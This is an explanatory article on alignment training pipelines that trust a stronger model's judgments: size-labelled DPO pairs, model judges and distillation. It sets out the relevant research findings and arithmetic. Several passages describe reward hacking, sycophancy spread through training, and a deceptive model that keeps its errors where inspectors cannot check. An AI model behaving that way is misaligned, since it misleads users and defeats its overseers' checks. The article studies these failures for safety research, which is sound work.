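# Assuming the Stronger Model Is Right in AI Alignment Training

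## What it means to trust the stronger model

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but will not reliably answer a question. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and to give some kinds of answer rather than others. Each of these later stages needs a signal of what counts as a good answer. People once supplied nearly all of that signal, but other models now supply much of it.

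Cost explains a good part of the change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) estimates that a human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, and one from a leading model costs under a cent. Some outputs are also too hard for people to grade. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code.

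Many alignment training methods assume, without checking, that the stronger model's output is correct, or that it is better than a weaker model's. The stronger model is the one with the higher average score on the tasks in question. Methods don't need this assumption when ground truth is easy to obtain. Ground truth is the correct answer as determined by something other than the models being compared, such as a test suite or a verified solution.

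A model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), is only a rough guide to its strength. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared the smaller and larger models of six providers on 3,076 medical questions. The larger model scored higher in nearly every pair, by 8.7 percentage points on average. But two of the smaller models differed by 24.4 points, more than the gap between any smaller model and the same provider's larger model. Training can matter more than size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on human feedback, and human raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

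### The basic training methods

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token, including any mistakes they contain.

In preference learning, a labeller marks one answer to each prompt as chosen and another as rejected. Training on these preference pairs shifts the model towards answers like the chosen ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate model to score answers.

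A reward model is such a scoring model. It learns from many preference pairs to give any answer a single score, r. In the usual version, the probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the reward model learns as readily from a pair of false answers as from a pair that contains a true one.

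A model judge is a language model that receives grading instructions, a prompt and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. It can replace the labeller or the reward model. Reinforcement learning on its verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI combined the first three of these into one pipeline. Forty contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for another 33,000, and reinforcement learning against the reward model used 31,000 more. People supplied the judgment at each point where the pipeline needed an opinion about quality. Using a stronger model at any of those points, without checking its judgments, assumes that the stronger model is right.

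### Three forms of the premise

The premise can mean any of three things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. The stronger model is better on average.
2. It is better on each item, or at least wherever the two models disagree.
3. It stays better once developers train another model against its verdicts.

The stronger model is by definition better on average, but only on tasks where somebody has measured both models. That average is little help in deciding which model is right on a single item. For example, suppose a strong model is right on 90% of 1,000 yes/no questions and a weak one is right on 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

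| | Weak model right | Weak model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model right** | 630 | 270 |
| **Strong model wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The models agree on 660 questions, and on 30 of those they agree on the wrong answer. They disagree on the other 340. The strong model is right on 270 of these, so a rule that always takes its answer is wrong on the remaining 70. The strong model is 90% accurate overall but only 79% accurate on the questions where the choice between the two models matters.

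The rule still has some justification. On yes/no questions, the model with the higher average always wins most of the disagreements over the whole pool, because its wins minus its losses (270 − 70) must equal the gap between the two total scores (900 − 700). This holds whether or not the errors are independent. It doesn't guarantee that the stronger model is right in any one disagreement, or in most of the disagreements within a part of the pool.

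Suppose that in one domain the strong model scores 60% and the weak one still scores 70%. Out of 1,000 questions in that domain, the strong model alone is right on 180 and the weak model alone is right on 280. The strong model is therefore right in only 39% of the disagreements, and always siding with the weak model would be better. The strong model can still average 90% overall despite such a domain. If the domain makes up 100 of the original 1,000 questions, the strong model needs 840 right answers on the other 900.

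The same thing happens with real models on a smaller scale. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues compared different sizes of BERT, an early Google language model, on three standard text classification tasks. The largest version beat a much smaller one by 2 to 10 points overall. After allowing for the randomness of training, they still found it worse on at least 1 to 4% of the items. *Predicting on the Edge* (2022) cites a closer result, in which the larger BERT did better on 7% of items and worse on 4.5%. The larger model therefore did better on about 61% of the items where the two differed. These models are old and small, and the percentages will not carry over to current ones, but the same arithmetic applies.

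The example's weakest assumption is that the two models' errors are independent. Models often fail on the same items. When errors are correlated in this way, the stronger model is right in a larger share of the disagreements, but more of its mistakes go unnoticed because both models give the same wrong answer.

In the third form, one model's verdicts train another, which also assumes that a model good at a task is good at grading it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists the belief that language models are capable evaluators among the field's untested assumptions. Some researchers reply that comparing two answers is easier than writing one, so a model may judge well even on tasks it does badly. The paper maintains that weakness at a task may still undermine a model's validity as a judge of it.

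Suppose, though, that the judge is good, and gives the right verdict on 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A student model (the model in training) makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and gets 10 right. The judge passes 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 wrong attempts. Its accuracy is still 90%, but 99 of the 108 attempts it rewards are wrong. Training then makes answers like those 108 more common. If the 99 wrong ones share a feature that misled the judge, such as length or a confident tone, the student produces more of it and the judge's error rate rises. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets more reward through errors in how the reward is given, without doing the task better.

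*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the human labellers, so the researchers could track the true score while they trained against an imperfect copy. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true score rose roughly with the square root of the distance between the trained model and its starting point, and then fell. The same rise and fall appears in DPO, which has no reward model. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model. The usual remedy is a penalty on that same distance, which limits how hard training can push but does not correct the judge's errors.

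### Three ways of being wrong

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in where their errors fall. Here are three ways the strong model could have produced its 100 wrong answers out of 1,000.

A model is confidently wrong when it gives a false answer while assigning it high probability or stating it without doubt. These errors come from gaps in what it learned. They are scattered, though perhaps more common in some subjects than in others, and don't depend on who is asking or checking, so spot checks work well. Someone who verifies 50 random answers has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

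Sycophancy means favouring what the user or judge already believes or wants to hear over what is true. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model warmly agreed with a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Sycophantic errors tend to match what the listener already believes. Suppose the listener is the weak model, which is wrong on 300 of the questions, and all 100 of the strong model's errors fall among those 300. The two now disagree on only 200 questions, and the strong model is right on every one of them. Its mistakes are all on questions where the two models agree, so anyone who looked only at the disagreements would conclude that the premise held perfectly.

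Deception means presenting as true or good something that the model itself represents as false or bad. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which is reporting what is so. A confident wrong answer can therefore be honest, if the model believes it. A model that deceives and also scores well under inspection must be accurate wherever an inspector can look, so its errors concentrate where nobody can check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and all the errors are among 200 questions that nobody can verify. Spot checks on the other 800 will never find an error, even though the model does no better than a coin flip on the 200.

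The pattern of errors in the training labels also affects what a student learns. Random errors are hard to imitate because there is no rule to learn, while errors with a regular cause are much easier. Burns and colleagues warn that a student can learn a supervisor's systematic errors along with the task, and in their first experiments students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. Errors in labels from models tend to be regular. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias.

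### Origins in distillation and amplification

Training one model on another's output predates chatbots. Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed a group of models into a single small one, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) later named the general method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A large teacher model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a small student model learns to match these probabilities. Even the low probabilities are informative. A picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The student can learn from these ratios how the teacher generalises.

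On a test of handwritten digit recognition, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the digit only from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

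Trusting the teacher was a mild assumption in this setting because a test set with known answers had shown how good it was. Hinton and colleagues also found that adding the correct labels, when available, improved the student significantly. But the method runs just as well on unlabelled data, where the teacher's outputs are the only labels.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a way to create a stronger teacher when none exists. A human splits a question into subquestions, gives them to several copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved model. At each point, the human working with the copies should be "modestly smarter" than the model alone. The process uses no outside measure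 of a good answer, so it depends on the assumption that a human can coordinate several copies to do better than one.

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up real problems in the same way. The overseer's advantage is that it can answer harder questions, but it can lose some accuracy in doing so, because a combined answer is usually right only if several partial answers are. If three independent partial answers are each right 90% of the time, all three are right 73% of the time.

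Later pipelines put their trust in different places, and in weak-to-strong training the teacher is the weaker model.

| Pipeline | Trusted party | What the premise replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs labelled by model size | The larger model, whose answer counts as chosen | A labeller's comparison of the two answers |
| Distillation | The teacher | Verified answers |
| AI feedback | The model judge | Human preferences or scores |
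| Weak-to-strong training | The weak supervisor, and the stronger student where it departs from the supervisor's labels | Ground-truth labels |
| Unsupervised elicitation | The strong model's consistency with itself | Outside labels of any kind |
| Debate | Two strong debaters, each as a check on the other | The judge's own ability to verify the answer |

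## Preference pairs that mark the larger model's answer as better

Some developers build preference pairs by having a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt. They mark the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, then train a student on the pairs with DPO. Nobody reads either answer. The labels rely entirely on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better, so a pair is mislabelled whenever the larger model is wrong and the smaller one is right.

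Labeling answers by model size is attractive because the labels are free. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of having OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the answers for one open dataset at about $10,000.

### How the labels enter the loss

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, give the standard DPO loss. For one pair it is:

loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

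Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student writes answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the student made before training. β is a scaling constant, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z).

At the start, the student and the frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β = 1 and training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between the logarithms is log 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss drops to 0.22. The loss can also drop while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

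When preference pairs are labeled by model size, the larger model writes every chosen answer and the smaller model writes every rejected one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that the reward that best fits these labels is log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)], where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the larger and the smaller model would write answer y. A correct answer gets a high reward only to the extent that the larger model is more likely than the smaller one to write it, and the same is true of a long answer or a bulleted list.

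### From ALMoST to released models

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used the rule that a larger model's answer is better to train a model called ALMoST. The researchers gave prompts of varying quality to Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They ranked five combinations of model and prompt in advance, placing larger models and better prompts higher, and used the rankings to create preference pairs for a reward model.

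They admitted that these assumptions were "often wrong" and filtered the pairs. One filter removed evasive answers and many suspiciously short ones. Another kept a pair only if a reward model trained on data from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, agreed with the label. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs, about 13,000, matched human preferences in a separate dataset 65.2% of the time. Without the first filter, the rate was 55.5%, lower than the 59.4% achieved by always picking the longer answer.

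The prompt mattered more than the model's size. In 160 comparisons with a standard 7B model (one with 7 billion parameters), LLaMA-7B with a carefully written prompt won 52 and LLaMA-30B with an ordinary prompt won 39. With the same prompt, though, the larger model won more often.

Geng and colleagues dropped the filters two years later, and their version has been used to train released models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training includes a DPO stage. According to Blank and colleagues, the DPO data for the 7B Instruct model contains 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, in which the answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is marked as better than the one from its smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Another 125,000 pairs come from a pool of 23 models and were judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

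### What size labels buy

Geng and colleagues first asked whether weak answers could improve a stronger model. They took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed answers from models near or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Fine-tuning made the model imitate answers worse than its own, whereas DPO used only the contrast between the two answers in each pair. The DPO result is evidence that weak pairs can help, but GPT-4's judgments, not model size, determined which answer was marked as better.

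Their next experiment did use model size to decide which answer to prefer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, and its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they trained it to prefer the 3B model's answers instead, its average fell to 63.2. The order therefore matters, although both effects are under one point.

The larger test started from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used GPT-4o to grade answers from a pool of strong models. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced each pair of answers with one from Qwen 2.5 3B, marked as better, and one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 8B student's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when it was trained on the original preference data. The 3B model's average (57.5) was about the same as the student's before this training, but it was much better at some tasks, such as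 the MATH benchmark, where it scored 63.1 and the student 31.2. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from simply imitating a model that was better at math.

GPT-4o agreed with the size labels on 80.5% of these 264,806 pairs and preferred the smaller model's answer on the other 52,000 or so. Yet training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the size labels gave a slightly lower average, 62.9.

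GPT-4o is also a model, so agreement with it doesn't show that a label is correct. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size labels with known answers. Exact matching found one right answer and one wrong one in only 17.6 to 23.6% of the pairs, and in most of the others both answers were wrong. Among the pairs with one right answer, the size label marked that answer as better in 84.5 to 89.1% of those from agentic tasks, in which a model acts over several steps, but in only about 66% of those from reasoning tasks.

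In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation of how training can work with labels like that. They paired a single model's answers to maths problems in all four combinations of right and wrong, and trained an 8B reasoning model on each combination. The model's maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, but only by about a point. Most of the benefit seems to come from something other than the final answer, perhaps how well the reasoning steps follow from one another. A higher benchmark score after training on size-labelled pairs is therefore poor evidence that the labels were correct.

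Results also depend on which two models supply the pair. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Preferring the 72B model to the 32B or the 14B model made the student worse. They suspect that both answers in those pairs were far better than anything the student would write, and that DPO made both less likely. A study by He and colleagues, which used judge scores, got its best results from pairs with a moderate gap in which both answers scored highly.

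### When noisy labels point the right way

The argument for labelling pairs by model size is that the labels only need to be right on average. If the larger model's mistakes follow no pattern, the mislabelled pairs mostly cancel out, while its general advantage adds up over thousands of pairs.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that answers yes or no according to which side of a boundary a question falls on. Each question is a point in d-dimensional space, and the truth and each model are directions in that space. A model's error rate is its angle from the truth divided by 180 degrees, so a student with 80% accuracy is 36 degrees from the truth.

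Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of these angles for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Training moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. This difference always points partly towards the truth, by an amount α_c − α_r, even if the student is already better than both teachers. The rest of it consists of the teachers' errors. Training can improve the student when

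(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀N

where N is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the two teachers' errors. It is positive when the stronger teacher shares the student's mistakes more than the weaker teacher does. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so for random teachers N is close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of an 80% accurate student with teachers at 70% and 60%. Above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

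The improvement may be tiny. If none of the three models' errors overlap, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% accuracy, and training has to stop near that point. If it continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along the difference between its teachers and is right only 57% of the time, less often than either teacher.

The bigger difficulty is that the argument holds only if errors point in random directions, and real models' errors are often correlated. In the example, a cosine of 0.16 between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors is enough to turn the gain into a loss. Wrong labels also don't cancel out if they share a cause, such as a tendency to reward answers that accept a user's false claims.

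### Training exaggerates any consistent difference

Geng and colleagues also ran a toy experiment that used the number of sections with bold headings in an answer as an obvious measure of "quality". Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 sections on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that marked a three-section answer as better than a two-section one raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs in which both answers had three sections left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

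No answer in the training data had more than three sections, but the student learned to favor more headings and used far more than any example it had seen. Weak pairs can improve a strong model through this kind of extrapolation, which amplifies unwanted differences just as effectively.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how strongly a stylistic feature gives away the label. If the larger model's answers have the feature with probability p_c and the smaller model's with probability p_r, the feature alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

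½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, an answer with bullet points is the chosen one 70% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap between the two rates stays the same.

The larger model's answers often differ from the smaller model's in length or formatting. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, and Gemma 2 27B did so in 87% of its pairs with Gemma 2 9B. Two pairings of OLMo 2 models had almost no difference in length, but on maths problems a classifier given only the answers' formatting could still separate one pairing's chosen answers from its rejected ones fairly well. For another pair of models, it separated them perfectly.

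Curci and colleagues then trained a 1B OLMo 2 model on several such pairings, and its average score fell by 0.1 points. Training on the original dataset, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, raised it by 4.8 points. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that size-labelled pairs matched judged data on both Tülu 3 and the 7B OLMo 2. The two studies used different students and model pairs, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Curci and colleagues attribute their result to stylistic differences, but they didn't remove those differences and train again, so their evidence for the cause is indirect.

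### If the larger model is more flattering or more assertive

Models also differ in how readily they agree with the user, and Blank and colleagues tested how this tendency changes during training. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with replies such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. Olmo 3 7B did so 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% after DPO. The later reinforcement learning didn't undo the increase.

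When they trained on the judged pairs alone, the rate was 21.1%. They also trained the same starting model on size-labelled pairs from different teachers, in both orders:

| Chosen model (its own rate) | Rejected model (its own rate) | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
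| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |

In the first row, the student became far more sycophantic than either teacher, much as the toy model wrote far more headings than any of its examples. Size itself isn't the cause, because in the OLMo 2 rows the smaller model is the more sycophantic one, and choosing the larger model's answers left the student about as sycophantic as before. Reversing the Qwen labels doesn't fix the problem, because the student's score on a general knowledge test then fell from about 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to give a usable answer.

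The results come from student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation. They also depend on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, and DPO didn't increase that rate.

Safety can shift in a similar way. Geng and colleagues found that their best pairs, which preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to those of the 1.5B model, lowered the student's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, and they suggest that the student learned this difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, and a Llama pair lowered it to 82.0 even though the larger Llama was harder to jailbreak than the smaller one.

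Blank and colleagues didn't measure assertiveness, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the larger model hedges in 20% of its answers and the smaller one in 50%. By Curci and colleagues' formula, the absence of hedging then identifies the chosen answer 65% of the time. Size labels mark the larger model's confident mistakes as chosen along with its confident correct answers, so the student could learn to sound certain without becoming more accurate, and so be confidently wrong more often.

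Using more models helps somewhat. Curci and colleagues drew pairs from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores without a judge, and three of their four students improved more than they had with a single pair of models. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy in Tülu 3, which used both many models and a judge, fell slightly during DPO, from 11.4% to 7.0%, whereas size-labelled Qwen pairs on the same prompts raised it to 27.0%. But a large pool cancels out only the quirks that differ between models. If stronger models in general write longer answers or agree more readily with the user, the chosen answers will still tend to be longer or more agreeable.

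## Distillation: copying a stronger teacher

Size-labelled preference pairs only compare a strong model with a weaker one. Distillation drops the weaker model and trains the student to copy the teacher, including its mistakes, because the training signal doesn't depend on whether the teacher is right.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

The older form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers that the teacher wrote. For each token of an answer, the developer computes the probability that the student assigns to that token given the preceding text. Training minimises the sum of −log(student probability) over all the tokens.

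A token the student already gave a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to this sum, and a token it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens the student was unlikely to write.

A developer with access to the teacher's full list of probabilities can train the student to match those instead, as Hinton and colleagues did. The target is the same in both cases. As Lambert explains, minimising this loss on a fixed teacher's output is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

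KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to v. The divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token. A student that reached zero would make all the teacher's errors just as often as the teacher does.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes two further weaknesses. Teacher-written text covers only the situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake the teacher would never make, it has seen no examples of how to recover, and its errors can compound. The student can also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

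### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores it:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The developer runs the teacher over that answer and records the probability it gives to each token the student chose.
3. Each token gets the score A = log(teacher probability / student probability).
4. Reinforcement learning makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

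The average of −A over the student's own choices is the reverse KL divergence:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ S(v) log [S(v) / T(v)]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the student for neglecting things the teacher does. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so it penalises the student for doing things the teacher wouldn't. If a teacher begins half its proofs one way and half another, forward KL trains the student to use both openings, while reverse KL penalises it only modestly for always using one.

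Suppose a question has two possible answers. The student gives the correct one a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives it 0.2. If the student writes the correct answer, A is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, and training makes that answer less likely. If it writes the wrong one, A is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.7, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. The reverse KL falls from 0.38 to zero as the student's probability for the correct answer drops to the teacher's 0.2.

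A correct answer can get a negative score even when the teacher assigns it a high probability, because the score compares the two models' confidence and doesn't check the answer. If the student assigns the answer a probability of 0.99 and the teacher assigns it 0.90, A is about −0.1.

On-policy distillation is popular because it takes little compute. Reinforcement learning on final answers gives one score per attempt, while on-policy distillation gives one for every token. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Alibaba's report on Qwen3 for AIME 2024, a set of American competition maths problems. A model already trained on teacher-written text scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Fu, Huang and colleagues also mention the developers' reports on MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as examples of on-policy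 distillation or something close to it.

### Stronger models are not always better teachers

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether stronger models make better teachers. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small students on each set of answers. Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B, and Gemma 2 9B was better than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student.

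"Better" here means that GPT models preferred the student's answers. In a comparison of seven teachers, GPT-4 came last, perhaps because its answers were shorter and the judge favoured long ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about which teachers make students more accurate.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a very strong model's answers can be too different from anything a small student would write. To predict which teachers would work best, they took the average score a reward model gave each teacher's answers and reduced it when the student found those answers unlikely. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the real one. Using the reward model's score alone gave a correlation of 0.87, so the adjustment for the student added very little.

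In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used maths problems, so they could check the answers. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no post-training. Two of the teachers were Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that had been trained with reinforcement learning on maths. The smaller teacher averaged 50.2 on seven benchmarks and the larger one 65.4, but the student scored lower with the larger teacher (26.7) than with the smaller one (28.1).

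They explain the difference with a measure they call informativeness:

I = (average A in correct answers) − (average A in wrong answers)

The averages are per token, over answers the student wrote. If correct answers average −0.30 and wrong ones −0.20, informativeness (I) is −0.10, and the wrong answers get the milder penalty. The 4B teacher's informativeness stayed negative throughout training. The 1.7B teacher's started negative but later turned positive, and the student's accuracy then rose sharply.

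The paper describes this failure as larger than its own results show. The text says the 4B teacher's student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training, but the final results list 13.5% for what appears to be the same set-up. The ranking of the teachers also reversed when the student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. That student averaged 34.4 on four maths competitions with the 4B teacher and 33.4 with the 1.7B teacher. The teachers themselves averaged 54.0 and 33.4, so a teacher about 20 points stronger produced a student only one point better.

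Other teachers also score wrong answers above right ones fairly often. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that teachers gave to a student's right and wrong answers to the same question. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, Qwen3 teachers with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored the wrong answer higher 59.7%, 61.5% and 65.6% of the time, respectively. On maths, the rate was 35 to 39% and was slightly lower for larger teachers. Each score is a total over the whole answer, so answer length also affects it.

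### Scores that contradict the correct answer

Ding and Zhang's *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) looked at the final-answer tokens in one correct and one wrong solution by Qwen3-1.7B to each of 500 maths questions. A score contradicts ground truth if it is negative for a correct answer or positive for a wrong one.

A 4B teacher penalised 20.4% of the correct answers and rewarded 40.8% of the wrong ones, so 30.6% of its scores contradicted ground truth. That rate was 34.7% for a 30B teacher and 50.6% for a 235B one. The 235B teacher penalised nearly everything, including 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the wrong ones. Penalising every answer would give a rate of exactly 50%, because half the answers in the sample were correct. Ding and Zhang think this happens because a large teacher would rarely write anything like the student's text, so it assigns a low probability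 to nearly all of that text.

Their count uses only the sign of each score, so it may overstate the problem. If the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.999 and the teacher gives it 0.998, that counts as a contradiction, although the score is too small to matter. In training with the 4B teacher, 51.7% of all tokens had scores within 0.0001 of zero.

To test whether the contradictions did any harm, they trained one student on all its attempts, one only on attempts with contradictory scores and one only on attempts without them. All three reached about the same accuracy on AIME 2024 after a similar number of steps, so filtering by verified answers didn't help here. One possible reason is that the filter used only the final answer, which is a few tokens at the end of a long solution. The scores on the rest of the solution may have been much the same in all three groups.

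### Does the teacher's knowledge reach the student?

Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher. They gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens that the student had given the lowest probability when it generated them, and ignored the rest. The student improved about as much as it did with the 4B teacher. When they used a fixed score of +0.2 instead, the student's output became garbled.

Penalising unlikely tokens moves probability towards the tokens the student already prefers. A refined version, with larger penalties where the student was less certain, used neither a teacher nor correct answers. It raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 13.4% to 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for on-policy distillation.

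The student could probably already do most of this maths. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and Ding and Zhang switched it off for training. With the mode on, the untrained student scores 46.6%. Under the fixed penalty, its solutions grew to about 12,000 tokens, so much of the improvement may come from the return of long reasoning.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Distilled students did much better than the base model when they had few attempts, but the base model almost caught up when it had many. Distillation had mainly made correct solutions more frequent, and the base model could already produce most of them.

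A rise in benchmark scores after distillation is weak evidence that the teacher's judgments were correct, because a signal with no information about the answers can produce the same rise. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that even preference pairs that ranked wrong answers above right ones improved the student.

Distillation does still transfer something from the teacher. LMSYS (2026), an open-source AI group, used on-policy distillation without any reward for correct answers, and the student took on its teacher's shorter reasoning while keeping its performance. This change is hard to explain without the teacher, because Ding and Zhang's fixed penalty made answers longer. Their experiment also covers only one small student, on maths. However, when the student has none of the relevant knowledge, Thinking Machines Lab recommends training it on text first.

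### Which errors the student copies

Planted errors are a cleaner test of what a student copies. If a student almost never made an error before training but makes it afterwards, it probably learned it from the teacher. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from four model families to end an eight-item list after the seventh item in about a fifth of their answers. The students initially did this in at most one of 808 samples.

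They then trained each student on its own answers, using either forward or reverse KL. With forward KL, the student learns to predict, at each position in its own text, a token drawn from the teacher. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05. The results differed in the same way for two errors planted in database queries.

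The difference comes from how much each method trains on things the student rarely does. Let p be the student's probability of making the error and q the teacher's. At each visit to the point where the error can occur, training pushes the log-odds of the error, log[p/(1 − p)], by an amount proportional to:

- forward KL: 2(q − p)
- reverse KL: 2p(1 − p) × (log[q/(1 − q)] − log[p/(1 − p)])

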